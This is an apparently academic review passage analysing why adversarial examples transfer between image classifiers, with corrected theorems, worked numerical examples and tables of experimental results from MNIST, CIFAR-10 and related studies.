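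E[−yα] ≥ 1 + (√(1 − Δ²)/Δ) · E[|β|]

The published condition can wrongly predict that a shift will succeed. Suppose that Δ = 0.6, that every representation starts at its class mean, and that the decision boundary lies midway between the means. Suppose also that the shift gives every input −yα = 1.7 and yβ = 1, with s = 0.8. The published condition requires an average −yα of at least 1.67, so it holds. But in units of ‖w‖‖δ_φ‖, each signed score starts at 0.6, loses 1.02 and gains 0.8. It ends at 0.38, which is still positive, so the model classifies every input correctly. The corrected condition requires an average of at least 2.33, which this shift does not reach.

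### The test on 3s and 7s

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues tested the theorem on MNIST 3s and 7s with ε = 4, a root-mean-square change of about 0.14 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Some shifted images contain a faint trace of the other digit, but their correct labels remain obvious. The last two columns of the table give the published and corrected factors for each model's value of Δ.

| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on shifted images | Δ | Published condition met? | Published factor | Corrected factor |
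|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes | 0.96 | 1.69 |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes | 0.47 | 1.08 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No | 0.27 | 0.78 |

The correction doesn't change the results for two of the four models. The linear model has no sideways movement, so the factor doesn't affect it. The convolutional network already failed the original condition, so it also fails the corrected one, which is stricter. The quadratic model and the fully connected network might fail the corrected condition, but Tramèr and colleagues don't give the values of α or β needed to check.

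This uncertainty affects their main conclusion. They found that linear and quadratic models without a positive Δ had low accuracy on this task. Since the quadratic representation also met the published condition, they concluded that adversarial examples would transfer between any accurate linear and quadratic classifiers for this task. The 49% error of their own quadratic model shows that the shift works well on that model, whatever the factor's value. But the claim about every accurate quadratic model depends on the theorem, and therefore on the unreported values.

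The convolutional network has the largest Δ of the four, so a poorly aligned readout does not explain why it resisted the shift best. Evidently, the shift did not move the output of its convolutional layers far enough along the line between the class means. Even so, it misclassified 24% of the shifted images, compared with 0.1% of the originals. The condition is sufficient for vulnerability, but a model that fails it may still be vulnerable.

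These error rates are not transfer rates, because nobody computed the perturbation on a source model. They also do not show how often the same image fooled two models. If all four models saw the same test images, at least 10% of the images must have fooled both the linear and the quadratic model, since their error rates of 61% and 49% add up to 110%. The linear and convolutional models, however, could have been fooled by entirely different images. An attacker who follows a source model's gradient may also arrive at a perturbation quite different from r, to which the theorem does not apply.

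Similar shifts worked on other tasks. With all ten MNIST digits, Tramèr and colleagues moved each pixel by 0.3 according to the sign of the difference between two class means, and accuracy fell to between 2% (linear model) and 66% (convolutional network). On the Android programs of DREBIN, changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no features lowered a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%. The mean of all malicious programs is probably not a possible program, so the shift can work even when the class means are not meaningful examples.

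In 2025, Gupta and colleagues summarised this account as tracing failed transfer to "the pseudo-linearity of the gradient vectors", which does not match the theorem. In the theorem, pseudo-linearity helps a perturbation succeed. It also describes how the representation responds to one particular shift of finite length, whereas the gradient describes infinitesimal changes and also depends on the readout.

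### Directions shared by accurate classifiers

In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) proved that all linear classifiers that correctly classify a given training set share an adversarial direction. This direction is given by w*, the weight vector of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. A long enough step along w* moves any training point across the boundary of each of the other classifiers.

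The proof uses a standard fact about w*. It is a weighted sum of the training points, w* = Σλᵢyᵢxᵢ, in which no λᵢ is negative and Σλᵢyᵢ = 0. For any other accurate classifier with weights w and constant b,

w · w* = Σλᵢyᵢ(w · xᵢ) = Σλᵢyᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) > 0

Adding b does not change the sum because Σλᵢyᵢ = 0. The sum is positive because an accurate classifier gives every training point a positive signed score, so the two weight vectors are less than 90° apart.

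Attacks on one classifier can fail to transfer to another even when a common direction fools both. For example, two classifiers with b = 0 and weights (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) both correctly classify a positive point at (1, 0) and a negative one at (−1, 0). An attack on the first classifier moves the positive point almost straight down and fools it after a distance of about 0.1, but this step pushes the point further into the correct class of the second. Moving the point left, along the maximum-margin direction, fools both classifiers once the distance exceeds 1. That step is about ten times as long, and an attack that follows either classifier's gradient would not find it.

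Charles and colleagues place no limit on the length of a step. No single length is enough for every training point and every accurate classifier, although they state that one is. If the training set also has a positive point at (1, 5), the maximum-margin direction is still horizontal, and the classifier with weights (0.1, 1) needs a step of more than 51 at that point. The required length grows without limit as the first weight shrinks from 0.1 toward zero.

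Their results extend to classifiers trained on different data. Suppose two linear classifiers, without constants, learn from separate samples of n inputs drawn from the same distribution. Let ρ be the largest share of its own sample that either classifier fails to get right with a signed score of at least 1, and let B and R be upper limits on the lengths of the weight vectors and the inputs. With probability at least 1 − 4/n², a single direction works against both classifiers on at least

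(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

inputs from each sample. For n = 10,000, ρ = 0.05 and BR = 10, this guarantees about 58% of each sample.

Charles and colleagues proved a similar result for two-layer ReLU networks whose output weights are all non-negative and which assign the negative class when the output is low. In such a network, the inputs classified as negative form a convex region, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Let v be the vector from a negative training point to a positive one. If any input could move along v forever without leaving the region, so could the negative training point, but that point reaches the positive one after a single step of v. Moving along v therefore eventually takes every negative input out of the region, in every accurate network of this kind. However, the step can be large. A full step from the negative training point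 turns one training image into another, which would not count as an adversarial example.

Linear classifiers also have convex regions, so v works on them too. The reverse can fail. Take positive points at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and a negative point at (0, −1), for which the maximum-margin direction is vertical. The ReLU network that the paper uses as a counter-example does not work as printed, because it gives the same output, 1/4, at (−1, 1) and (0, −1), which have different labels. Changing two signs and the decision rule repairs it:

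f(x) = max(0, x₁ − x₂/4 − ½) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂/4 − ½)

The network chooses the positive class when f(x) > 0, and it classifies all three points correctly. Moving the negative point straight up lowers both expressions inside the brackets, so the output stays at 0 however far the point moves. Moving either positive point straight down never brings the output to 0. So moving the training points in the maximum-margin direction never makes the network misclassify them. But if the negative point moves towards (1, 1), both the network and the maximum-margin classifier misclassify it once it is more than halfway there.

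In 2018, Charles and colleagues trained 50 linear support vector machines and 50 neural networks, each on 10,000 random MNIST images, and attacked them with up to 40 gradient steps. Adversarial examples computed on the neural networks fooled the linear models much more often than random noise did, but examples computed on the linear models fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise did. Szegedy and colleagues had found a similar imbalance in 2013.

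This imbalance is hard to reconcile with Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis. If neural networks closely resembled the linear classifier for the same data, a linear model's adversarial examples should fool them. A difference in margins could explain part of the gap, but examples computed on one neural network often fooled the others, so attacks of this size could cross the networks' margins.

### How training can produce a shared direction

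Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that training leads two-layer ReLU networks to a shared weakness. Tramèr and colleagues had taken each network's representation as given, and Charles and colleagues had assumed only that a classifier was accurate. The 2023 proof applies to d-dimensional data that form k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster means μⱼ have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another, which keeps the clusters far apart.

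The perturbation points along Σyⱼμⱼ, the sum of the cluster means with a minus sign for those in the negative class. When both classes have the same number of clusters, this is the same direction as δ in the theorem of Tramèr and colleagues. With high probability, the perturbation changes the predicted class of nearly all new inputs, for every network that training can converge to. The result does not depend on the network's width or starting weights. Frei and colleagues connect it with transfer.

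A linear classifier shows why the shift can be small. With weights w = Σyⱼμⱼ/d and exactly perpendicular means, the signed score at each cluster mean is 1. The weight vector has length √(k/d), so the boundary is √(d/k) from each mean, which is a tenth of the mean's length when there are 100 clusters. Because the classifier responds to all k cluster directions at once, small movements along them add up. The proof shows that trained ReLU networks, though not linear, are sensitive to all k directions in the same way.

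More robust networks exist for the same data. Frei and colleagues constructed one with a separate hidden unit for each cluster, so that only one unit responds to a typical input. In high dimensions, changing this network's classification takes a perturbation longer than √d/8, no matter how many clusters there are. Training does not produce this network, even with more than enough hidden units.

The proof assumes logistic or exponential loss and gradient descent with infinitely small steps, continued after the network fits the training data. An earlier theorem in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) covered only training inputs, and mainly data sets with fewer examples than dimensions. In that paper's experiments, however, the same small perturbation changed the labels of almost all examples in much larger data sets.

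The shared weakness may depend on the choice of hidden unit. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) studies similar clustered data and proves that a classifier built from modified ReLUs, each aligned with one cluster, withstands much larger perturbations than the ordinary ReLU version. The paper's claim that training leads to this classifier is a conjecture supported by experiments. If the conjecture is right, two networks trained on the same data could respond very differently to a shift between the class means.

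### Vulnerable models with no direction in common

Tramèr and colleagues also asked whether two accurate but vulnerable models must always share adversarial examples, and built a data set on which they do not. A case with three numbers shows how this is possible. Let an input be (u, a, b), and let the classes be

- positive: (1, ½, ½) and (1, −½, −½)
- negative: (−1, ½, −½) and (−1, −½, ½)

with equal frequency. A linear model can use the score u, and a quadratic model can use the product ab. Both are always right.

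At the input (u, a, b) = (1, ½, ½), the linear model's score, u, is 1 and the quadratic model's score, ab, is ¼. Changing u from 1 to −0.1 fools the linear model but leaves ab at ¼. Changing a from ½ to −0.1 fools the quadratic model by making ab −0.05, but leaves u at 1. The gradients, (1, 0, 0) and (0, ½, ½), are perpendicular, so a longer step along either one would not fool the other model. An attacker has to combine the two changes to fool both models.

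The pseudo-linearity condition rightly does not hold here. Both a and b average zero in each class, so the shift between the class means changes only u. A quadratic representation contains the products u², a², b², ua, ub and ab, and only ab has a different mean in the two classes. The shift changes u², ua and ub but not ab, so α = 0 at every step length and the representation moves only perpendicular to the difference between its class means.

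The experiment again used MNIST 3s and 7s. A linear and a quadratic model were both more than 98% accurate on the ordinary images, and more than 60% of adversarial examples made with a gradient step of length 4 transferred between them. Tramèr and colleagues then allowed negative pixel values and altered two pixels near the centre, giving them opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model cannot use this pattern, called an XOR artefact, but a quadratic model can, because the product of the two pixels identifies the digit perfectly.

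After training on the altered images, both models were still vulnerable, but the adversarial changes that fooled one did not fool the other. An ordinary gradient step fooled the linear model, and a sign change in the centre pixels fooled the quadratic one. The paper describes this second change as flipping the sign of the two pixels, but the attack must flip only one, because flipping both would leave their product unchanged.

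The quadratic model could still have relied on the shape of the digit, as it had on the ordinary images, but when given a pattern that predicted the label perfectly, it used that instead. Adversarial examples then stopped transferring, even though both models had access to every pixel. The pattern was artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real data set leads accurate models to rely on such different patterns.

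## The non-robust features account

Tramèr and colleagues deliberately added the pattern that stopped transfer in their XOR experiment. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary image datasets naturally contain non-robust features, which predict the label well but mean nothing to people.

### Useful, robustly useful and non-robust features

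Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function h that assigns a number to an input, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For two classes labelled y = ±1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

E[y · h(x)] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still correlates with the label after the worst permitted perturbation δ of each input:

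E[inf_δ y · h(x + δ)] ≥ γ

inf_δ means the lowest value that any permitted δ can produce. A useful, non-robust feature has a usefulness ρ clearly above zero but fails the second condition for every γ ≥ 0. Under attack, its average correlation with the label is negative, so it points towards the wrong class.

For a linear feature h(x) = u · x, the worst perturbation of length ε lowers y · h(x) by ε‖u‖ at every input, so a usefulness of ρ falls to ρ − ε‖u‖. Suppose an input consists of two independent measurements and the two classes are equally common. The first measurement averages 2 in the positive class and −2 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 2 within each class. The second averages 0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After each measurement is scaled to variance 1, their usefulness is 0.71 and 0.89. A perturbation of length 0.4 can lower the first only to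 0.57, but it can lower the second to −0.89. The second measurement therefore predicts the class better on ordinary data but is non-robust.

In this framework, a classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of its features. Ordinary training favours features only for their correlation with the label, whether or not they are robust. Adversarial training favours robust features because it minimises the loss after the worst perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues worked out the case of two classes that follow normal distributions. If the measurements are independent, the best-fitting classifier weights each one by its class mean divided by its variance. In the example, the weights are 0.5 and 20. At the positive class mean the score is 1 + 4 = 5, and lowering the second measurement by 0.4 changes the score to 1 − 4 = −3.

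In the normal-distribution model, all classifiers that learn from enough data end up with the same weights, so adversarial examples would always transfer between them. This illustrates why transfer happens. To cover failed transfer, the non-robust features account must also explain why two networks trained on the same task would use the task's features differently.

The definition also covers features that do not fit the idea behind it. For example, if a large amount of irrelevant, easily altered noise is added to a robust feature, the sum still predicts the label, but a small perturbation can reverse its prediction. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such mixtures cannot account for their main experiment, because an attack on a mixture would change only the noise, and a network could learn nothing about real classes from that.

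### Training on relabelled adversarial examples

The main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain information about the target class. Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. For each training image, they picked a class t and ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network choose t, limiting the length of the perturbation to 0.5. This limit corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.009 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then labelled the altered image t and trained a new network from scratch on these images alone. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. For example, a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They tested the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

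They chose the label t in two ways. In one version t was random, so the visible content of an image gave no information about its label. In the other, t was always the class after the image's original one in a fixed order, so the visible content predicted the label perfectly in training but was misleading in the test. A network that learned to recognise dogs by their shape would label every dog in the test as the next class.

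As a control, they repeated both versions with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network, which should make little use of non-robust features. The table shows accuracy on the unaltered test images. Guessing would score 10%, and ordinary training scored 95.3%.

| Choice of t | Perturbations from an ordinary network | Perturbations from an adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
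| Random | 63.3% | 25.2% |
| Next class in a fixed order | 43.7% | 5.8% |

The 25.2% in the control suggests that a perturbation can also add a little of the visible content of class t, which a network can learn from when t is random. Some of the 63.3% may come from this content too. The fixed order is a stricter test, because an image's visible content then consistently points to the wrong answer. The 43.7% must come mostly from patterns people do not see.

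Ilyas and colleagues also checked how often the networks trained with the fixed order gave the next class instead of the correct one. This happened for 16.2% of the test images with the network trained on the ordinary network's perturbations, and for 65.5% with the network trained on the control perturbations. The second network had mainly learned to label the visible objects with the next class. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, the networks trained on the ordinary network's perturbations scored 55% with random t and 44% with the fixed order, so overfitting to the original test images cannot explain much of the result.

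On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random t and 64.4% with fixed t. These scores are harder to interpret than the CIFAR-10 results because 118 of the 203 original categories in this version are dogs, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% unless the researchers balanced the test set.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the 2019 CIFAR-10 result in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, obtaining 62.0% with random t and 33.4% with fixed t. They also confirmed Preetum Nakkiran's 2019 objection that an attacker can construct adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network learns almost nothing about the real classes.

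### How a perturbation can carry information about a class

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that relabelled training can work in a simple case. They considered two classes, training images xₙ that are nearly perpendicular to one another, and a network with one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. After long training, such a network has the same decision boundary as the linear function

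F(z) = Σ λₙyₙ(xₙ · z)

in which every λₙ is positive. The most effective perturbation of length ε towards a label t = ±1 is therefore

r = tε · v/‖v‖, where v = Σ λₙyₙxₙ

The vector v is a weighted sum of all the training images, with a minus sign for those in the negative class. It contains information about both classes, though it may look like noise.

Now a second network of the same kind trains on the images xₙ + rₙ with the new labels tₙ. Its decision boundary is where the following sum equals zero, with λ′ₙ for the second network's own positive weights:

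Σ λ′ₙtₙ(xₙ · z)/Σ λ′ₙ + ε F(z)/‖v‖

The first term comes from the original images with their wrong labels tₙ, and if those labels are random, the contributions to it largely cancel. The second term comes from the perturbations and always has the same sign as F(z). Each perturbation contains a factor tₙ, which gives 1 when multiplied by the label, so the perturbations' contributions add up. For a test image that weakly resembles many training images, the first term grows no faster than d/N and the second grows as d/√N, where d is the number of pixel values and N the number of images. With enough images, the second term is larger and the new network gives the same classification as the original one. The exceptions are mainly test images that closely resemble a few particular training images.

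The proof permits only small perturbations, of length proportional to √(d/N), and requires the images to be nearly perpendicular. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removes the requirement that the images be nearly perpendicular. Their later theorem holds for any data but requires a hidden layer whose width grows with d². The perturbation is again close to a weighted sum of the training images. The two networks then agree on inputs far enough from the decision boundaries of two simpler functions, provided these functions agree.

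The first paper's theorem has a consequence for transfer, although neither paper proves a result about it. Suppose two networks train on the same images, which all have the same length and are perpendicular to one another. In the theorem, the largest λₙ is less than 3/s² times the smallest, where s is the slope of the leaky ReLU. With q = 3/s², a standard inequality implies that the cosine between the two networks' perturbations is at least 2q/(q² + 1). For s = 0.5 this is about 0.17, so a long enough step against either network will fool both. But if the networks train on separate sets of images, and every image in one set is perpendicular to every image in the other, their perturbations are also perpendicular, so an attack on one network has no effect on the other.

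Real images of the same class resemble one another, so separate training sets should reduce transfer without eliminating it. The MNIST results of Szegedy and colleagues in 2013 fit this prediction, although their two target networks also differed in layer sizes. In the perpendicular case, the second network learns the first network's decisions from a sum of particular training images, so training on relabelled images cannot by itself establish that a perturbation contains features common to the whole class.

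### When transfer should succeed and when it should fail

Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on independent samples of the same data are likely to learn similar non-robust features. This would also explain why Tramèr and colleagues found overlapping adversarial subspaces, since the shared directions would correspond to non-robust features that both models use in a similar way.

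"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) tested this explanation by training five network architectures on images that had been perturbed, using ResNet-50, toward the next class in a fixed order and relabelled as that class. An architecture that learns more from these images presumably picks up more of the features that ResNet-50 uses. The paper then measured how often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinarily trained networks of the same five architectures. Architectures that had scored higher after training on the relabelled images were fooled more often. The same was true for targeted attacks, which counted as successful only if the target model gave the chosen label.

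The feature account predicts this match, but there are only five data points and another explanation is possible. Some architectures may respond more strongly to faint patterns of any kind. They would then learn more from small perturbations and also be easier to fool with them, even if they did not share unusually many of ResNet-50's features. Testing several source architectures could separate the two explanations. If shared features are responsible, the ranking of the targets should change with the source.

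On this account, an adversarial example should fail to transfer if the target model does not use the features that the attack changed, as with the planted pattern in the XOR experiment. It may also fail if both models use the same features but give them different weights.

*Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) works out the second possibility mathematically for two linear classifiers. The data contain d weak features, each with mean ηy and variance 1. Classifier A gives them the weights 1, 2, …, d, and classifier B gives them the same weights in reverse order. With d = 1,000 and η = 0.11, each classifier is right more than 99% of the time. If an attacker shifts the first 500 features by 2η towards the other class, A is still right for about 93% of inputs but B is right for only about 7%, because B puts most of its weight on the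 features that changed.

The cosine between the two weight vectors is (d + 2)/(2d + 1), or about 0.5, so A and B are about 60° apart. Whether an attack transfers between them depends on how it limits the perturbation. After a step of length 4.5 along A's gradient, A still classifies about 7% of inputs correctly and B about 78%. FGSM, however, uses only the signs of the weights, which are all positive in both classifiers. It therefore moves every feature by the same amount, and a shift of 2η per feature makes both A and B misclassify almost every input. An attack that changes all the features either model uses can thus transfer even when the models have different weights.

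Adversarial training should make networks rely on fewer brittle features, and the features they still use may be more similar across networks. This would fit the 2026 results of Wang and colleagues, in which plain PGD transferred between adversarially trained classifiers about as well as OPS, an attack designed for transfer.

### Same mistakes and different mistakes

An example that fools both models may still make them predict different wrong classes. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) points out that many studies of transfer measure only whether the target model is wrong, not which class it predicts. In a paper revised in 2022, Waseda and colleagues focused on that class.

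They counted the same examples as the transfer rate does. For an altered image x′ with correct class y, to which the source gives the wrong answer y₁, the response of the target T falls into one of three groups:

- unfooled: T(x′) = y
- same mistake: T(x′) = y₁
- different mistake: T(x′) is neither y nor y₁

The three shares sum to 1. The same-mistake and different-mistake shares add up to the fooled ratio, which is the untargeted transfer rate. The same-mistake ratio is the targeted transfer rate only when y₁ is the class the attacker chose.

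Waseda and colleagues used three image datasets with ten classes each: Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing), CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (larger colour photographs, with only 5,000 for training). For Fashion-MNIST, they trained fully connected and convolutional networks, each with two or four main layers. For the other datasets, they trained VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, all convolutional. They trained three networks of each architecture, two from the same initial weights and one from different ones. The two with the same initial weights differed only in random details of training, such as the order of the images. They also used the source network at earlier stages of training as a target.

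They attacked 2,000 test images that all the networks classified correctly. They used the fast gradient method, which takes a single step like FGSM but limits the perturbation's total length, and PGD with ten steps. The limit was 1 for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5 for STL-10, which corresponds to root-mean-square changes of about 0.036, 0.018 and 0.030 per pixel value, respectively. They ran each attack both untargeted and targeted at a random class.

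When the target model erred, it usually made the same mistake as the source model. If it had picked a wrong class at random, only one error in nine would have matched. Matching mistakes were more common between similar architectures, such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and between a network and its earlier stages. Waseda and colleagues reason that a perturbation containing features of a class should push different models towards that class.

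The correlation between the fooled ratio and the same-mistake ratio was above 0.99 in every case plotted in the main paper. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the fooled ratio is the sum of the same-mistake and different-mistake ratios. The correlation will therefore be close to 1 whenever the different-mistake ratio stays roughly constant across target models, whatever the reason.

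They also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries along the source's gradient, using Tramèr and colleagues' inter-boundary distance averaged over 1,000 images. Its correlation with the same-mistake ratio was below −0.90, so models with closer boundaries made more of the same mistakes. A strong correlation with the fooled ratio would be expected, since the distance is measured in the direction of a one-step attack. The correlation with the same-mistake ratio also indicates that networks with similar boundaries around the correct class tend to have similar regions beyond them.

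Even nearly identical models made different mistakes. On STL-10, targeted one-step attacks caused different mistakes in around 20% of cases even when both networks had the same architecture and initial weights. Different mistakes also occurred between the source network and versions of it from earlier in training. Waseda and colleagues plotted the decision regions around a CIFAR-10 image of a bird and found areas where two versions of one network made different mistakes, though they were only 20 epochs (passes through the training data) apart.

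On CIFAR-10, larger perturbations more often made the source and target models predict the same wrong class, but the share of cases where they predicted different wrong classes stayed almost constant or rose. Some failures to transfer the same wrong class therefore have a cause other than too short a step. Short steps are a problem, however, for attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation. Two such attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, barely transferred on CIFAR-10, even to the source network's own checkpoint from epoch 80 of 100. The network's features presumably changed little in the last 20 epochs, so explaining this failure requires considering distances to decision boundaries as well as features.

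Waseda and colleagues also tested photographs of 100 aircraft variants, where a random wrong answer would match the source model's about 1% of the time. Untargeted attacks still caused the two models to make many of the same mistakes. When targeted attacks were transferred from ResNet-18 to VGG-16, 6.0% to 9.8% of VGG-16's errors matched ResNet-18's. When untargeted one-step examples led the models to different wrong answers, both answers were often aircraft by the same manufacturer, such as two Boeing variants. With targeted one-step examples, the manufacturers differed more often.

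The aircraft results suggest two reasons why models may disagree. They may recognise the same features but assign them to slightly different classes among several that look alike, or an attack that must reach a particular, dissimilar class may rely on features that only the source model uses. Waseda and colleagues favour the second explanation for targeted attacks, but say the difference between targeted and untargeted examples is still not fully understood.

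### One image, two wrong classes

Waseda and colleagues explain why two models make different mistakes on the same image by supposing that the image can contain non-robust features of two wrong classes. If a perturbed image of a cat has both "dog" and "frog" features, each model will predict the class whose features it gives more weight.

To test this, they designed an attack that sends two models to two different classes at once. It looks for a permitted input x′ that minimises the sum of the two losses,

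L₁(x′, t₁) + L₂(x′, t₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the losses of the two models and t₁ and t₂ are the classes chosen for them. Each step follows the sum of the two gradients. On CIFAR-10, over 90% of the altered images made both models give their assigned answers. The rate was 92.0% even for two ResNet-18 networks with the same initial weights.

The researchers then applied the relabelling method of Ilyas and colleagues twice to the same altered images. They labelled every image with the first model's class t₁ and trained new networks, then labelled every image with t₂ and trained again. The classes were random, so the visible content could not predict either set of labels. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, including results for two VGG-16 networks from the supplement to *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*.

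| Models attacked | Labels used for training | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | Class chosen for ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | Class chosen for VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18 networks | Class chosen for the first | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18 networks | Class chosen for the second | 59.2% | 58.9% |
| Two VGG-16 networks | Class chosen for the first | 63.5% | 68.8% |
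| Two VGG-16 networks | Class chosen for the second | 11.0% | 73.1% |

In most cases, the new network learned a good deal about the real classes from each set of labels. Accuracy was 62% to 83% on Fashion-MNIST and 18% to 58% on STL-10. The same altered images evidently contained usable information about two different wrong classes.

The paper states that accuracy was above the chance level of 10% for all pairs of attacked models and both sets of labels. But one result in its main table is 10.2%, for a ResNet-18 trained on the classes chosen for VGG-16. With 10,000 test images, chance alone produces differences of this size. The 11.0% in the supplement is slightly above chance but of no practical use.

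Failed training runs seem a more likely cause of ResNet-18's two failures than an inability to learn the features that VGG-16 uses, even though Waseda and colleagues searched over learning rates and other settings. When the attack was on two VGG-16 networks, a new ResNet-18 scored 63.5% with the first network's classes and 11.0% with the second's, although both networks had started from the same weights. A new VGG-16 scored 71.0% and 73.1% in the two cases where ResNet-18 failed, so the images did contain the information needed to learn the classes. Repeating the training with several random seeds would test this explanation.

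The experiment shows that one image can contain features of two classes, but not that different mistakes normally arise this way. The attack had access to both models and was designed to add features for each, whereas an ordinary attack has access only to the source model. A more direct test would collect ordinary adversarial examples that happened to cause different mistakes, label them with the target's wrong class, and train a new network on them. If the network then did well on unaltered images, the ordinary perturbations must have contained features of that class too. Waseda and colleagues leave open whether some mistakes have another cause.

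The attack's high success rate is also a poor measure of how differently two models use their features. An attacker who can see both networks may exploit small differences between them, because an image has thousands of pixel values to adjust. The attack succeeded on nearly identical networks, which suggests that small differences are enough.

### What changes when an attack uses two source models

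If different mistakes arise because models use features differently, an attack restricted to features that several models share should cause fewer different mistakes. Waseda and colleagues tested this with targeted PGD on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They computed one set of adversarial examples on ResNet-18 alone and another on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 together, counting ResNet-18 as the source and VGG-16 as the target in both cases. The table's percentages are recalculated from their counts, as shares of the examples that fooled ResNet-18.

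| Outcome | Attack on ResNet-18 alone | Attack on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| ResNet-18 fooled, VGG-16 unfooled | 3,910 (85.3%) | 1,954 (64.9%) |
| Different mistake | 250 (5.5%) | 216 (7.2%) |
| Same mistake | 426 (9.3%) | 842 (28.0%) |

With the two-model attack, the different-mistake ratio, as the paper defines it, rose from 5.5% to 7.2%. Waseda and colleagues reported that different mistakes decreased because the count fell from 250 to 216, but the attack also fooled ResNet-18 on far fewer images, 3,012 compared with 4,586. The fall in the count is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

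The rise could also have come from a change in the images rather than in the features. The two-model attack may have lost mainly the images on which VGG-16 was hard to fool, which would have raised the shares of both kinds of mistake. If the 3,012 images were a subset of the earlier 4,586 and included all 676 that had fooled VGG-16 before, the original attack would have had a different-mistake ratio of 8.3% on this subset (250 of 3,012), more than the two-model attack's 7.2%. Its same-mistake ratio would have been 14.1%, half of the two-model attack's 28.0%. Losing the harder images could therefore explain the whole rise in different mistakes, but not the rise in same mistakes.

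The prediction does better when different mistakes are measured as a share of the examples that fooled both ResNet-18 and VGG-16. This share fell from 37.0% to 20.4% when the attack targeted a second model, as one would expect if the perturbation contained features that more models use. But nearly all of the change came from additional same mistakes. Attacking a second model made the examples much better at moving VGG-16 to the source's wrong class, and there is no good evidence that it prevented different mistakes.

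## The linear feature correlation account

Waseda and colleagues inferred which features two networks share from the mistakes the networks make. Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, compared the features directly. They propose that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on the same task extract nearly the same features, up to an affine map (a linear transformation plus a constant shift). If φ_S and φ_T are the representations of the source and target models, the claim is that

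φ_T(x) ≈ Aφ_S(x) + c

with the same matrix A and vector c for every input x. Transfer should then become rarer if training breaks this relation.

If the relation held exactly at every input, the target's score would be

w_T · φ_T(x) + b_T = (Aᵀw_T) · φ_S(x) + constant

so the target would amount to the source's representation with a different readout. Any perturbation that fooled the source would probably fool the target too, provided that Aᵀw_T pointed in nearly the same direction as w_S. The matrix A need not be simple or close to the identity. Gupta and colleagues show that data-space attacks transfer perfectly between networks that compute the same function, even if one representation is a rotated copy of the other.

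### Networks far apart in parameter space

Wiedeman and Wang first tested a more obvious idea, that two networks have different weaknesses if their parameters are very different. They trained pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST and added a term to the training loss that held the two sets of parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, at a chosen squared distance D:

λ(D − ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²)²

D ranged from 1,000 to 3,000 in steps of 500. FGSM examples computed on one network fooled the other more often as the perturbation grew, but the transfer rate showed no relation to the distance between the parameters.

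Distance between parameters, however, is a weak measure of how differently two networks behave. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the network's function. So does doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. Training could therefore have met the distance requirement without making the networks behave differently.

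Wiedeman and Wang then took a late hidden layer from each network and used linear regression to predict the second network's features from the first's. The 2021 text gives the average correlation as "< 0.975" but describes it as a "high degree of correlation", so the "<" is presumably a misprint for ">". The correlation was high at every parameter distance, for adversarial examples as well as ordinary images.

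### R² and the correlation loss

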